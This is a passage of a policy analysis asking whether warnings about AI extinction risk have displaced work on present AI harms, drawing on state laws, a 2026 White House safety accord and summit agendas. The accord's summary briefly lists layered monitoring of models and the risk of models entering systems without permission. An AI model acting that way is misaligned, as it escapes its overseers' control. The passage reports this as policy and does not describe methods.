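Companies have also cut both ethics teams and teams working on extinction risk. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, so the letter can't have been the reason. OpenAI broke up its team on controlling superintelligence in May 2024. If work on extinction had been taking ethics researchers' budgets, companies should have been less likely to cut it. Inside a company, both kinds of work are more likely to lose funding to the next product than to each other.

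### Law

State legislatures have the longest record, and most of it concerns present harms. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 state AI laws by November 2025, 65 of them on deepfakes. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 159 for all of 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026, when legislators' interest had moved to companion chatbots. A typical example is Washington's new law, which, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), requires these chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm.

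Laws about catastrophic risk are rare by comparison. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing such risk and to send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state. New York passed a similar law in 2025. Illinois legislators approved a third in 2026, which would require a yearly outside audit.

The boldest proposal in Washington came two weeks after Coxon's thread. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before public release.

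*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, lists prison terms of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that can "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

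On 29 September the White House chose a voluntary deal instead. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
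3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports.

The accord names the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems without permission. The reported terms include nothing on discrimination, wages, children or deepfakes. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility". In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the year to form the internal teams and hire auditors.

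| Measure | Aimed at | Outcome | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State deepfake laws, 2025 | present harms | 65 passed | MultiState |
| California SB 243 on companion chatbots, 2025 | present harms | passed | MultiState |
| California SB 53, 2025 | catastrophic risk | passed | MultiState |
| New York law on the most advanced models, 2025 | catastrophic risk | passed | Brennen |
| State laws on companion chatbots, January–June 2026 | present harms | 14 passed | Brennen |
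| State laws on data centres, January–June 2026 | mostly present harms | 28 passed | Brennen |
| Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination | present harms | cut back in 2026 | Brennen |
| Illinois bill on the most advanced models, 2026 | catastrophic risk | through the legislature by July | Brennen |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | superintelligence | introduced | Roll Call |
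| White House accord, September 2026 | catastrophic risk | signed, voluntary | Mascellino |

A count of laws does not measure their strength. Of MultiState's 136 laws, 110 placed no mandates on private companies that build or use AI, and one deepfake law may matter far less than SB 53. But judging by this record, extinction does not appear to have taken over the agenda.

### Did either crowd out the other?

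The critics' best example is discrimination, which Gebru and Buolamwini are best known for studying. None of the broad state bills against algorithmic discrimination passed in 2025, and Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of such protection in 2026. But extinction talk is a poor explanation for these setbacks, because Colorado cut back its law while extinction warnings were out of fashion, before Coxon resigned.

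Federal pressure explains it better. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, but said the federal government should not interfere with state rules on child safety and data centres. States then passed many laws on those subjects. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced their choices, though he expects both subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

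Europe also reconsidered its AI rules before most of them had taken effect. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports a political agreement to modify and simplify parts of the EU's AI Act ahead of August 2026. The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, arguing mainly that businesses needed simpler rules and more time.

Congress in September 2026 is a harder case. Earlier that summer, its members had been introducing bills on chatbots, deepfakes and data centres (Constantin, 2026, *Congress's AI bill pile-up*). In June, the administration had offered to support laws on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). By late September, the talk in Washington was about superintelligence. If any of the earlier bills lost a hearing because of that, it would be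 displacement in the critics' sense. A researcher could look for evidence of this in committee calendars.

However, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. If extinction warnings produced so little legislation, they can't have displaced much legislation on other causes. The accord took up some of the White House's time, but an administration opposed to new AI rules seems unlikely to have spent that time on discrimination.

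The agendas of international meetings are a better place to look for displacement. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered harm to society, such as threats to democracy and human rights. The organisers said that other international processes were already dealing with present harms, which was reasonable if those processes got as much attention from heads of government. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. A summit this size is a small arena in Hilgartner and Bosk's sense, so one topic can easily take up most of the agenda.

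Elsewhere the two causes have often advanced together. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. California passed SB 53 and its chatbot law in the same session. In 2026 Connecticut regulated pricing algorithms and protected whistleblowers at companies that build the most advanced models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, one Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and another published a framework for "catastrophic" risks.

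This record helped change the mind of Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction warnings who regards AI as a normal technology. In 2025 he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction. He accepted Hoes and Gilardi's result for individual opinion, and he thought the two camps had repeatedly benefited from each other in policy since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

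The next Congress will provide a better test. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres, surveillance and chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hearings take up committee time, so they will show the committees' priorities better than these promises do. If the committees spend that time on superintelligence and never get to surveillance, the critics will have their first clear case of displacement in American law-making.

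### Verdicts

| Place | Has extinction talk displaced present harms? | Strength of the evidence | What could change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds | No, as far as stated worry goes | Fairly strong for brief exposure, weak for months of coverage | An experiment that exposes people for weeks and then makes them divide real money |
| News | Unknown, though some displacement in September 2026 is plausible | Weak, since it rests on theory and on climate change during Covid | A count of stories before and after 8 September |
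| Money | Probably not among private donors | Weak to moderate, with a few grants and no full totals | A record of all AI grants by purpose, or a funder that admits switching |
| Law | No in American states, possibly at summits and in Congress in September 2026 | Moderate for the states, weak elsewhere | Committee calendars for 2026 and 2027 |
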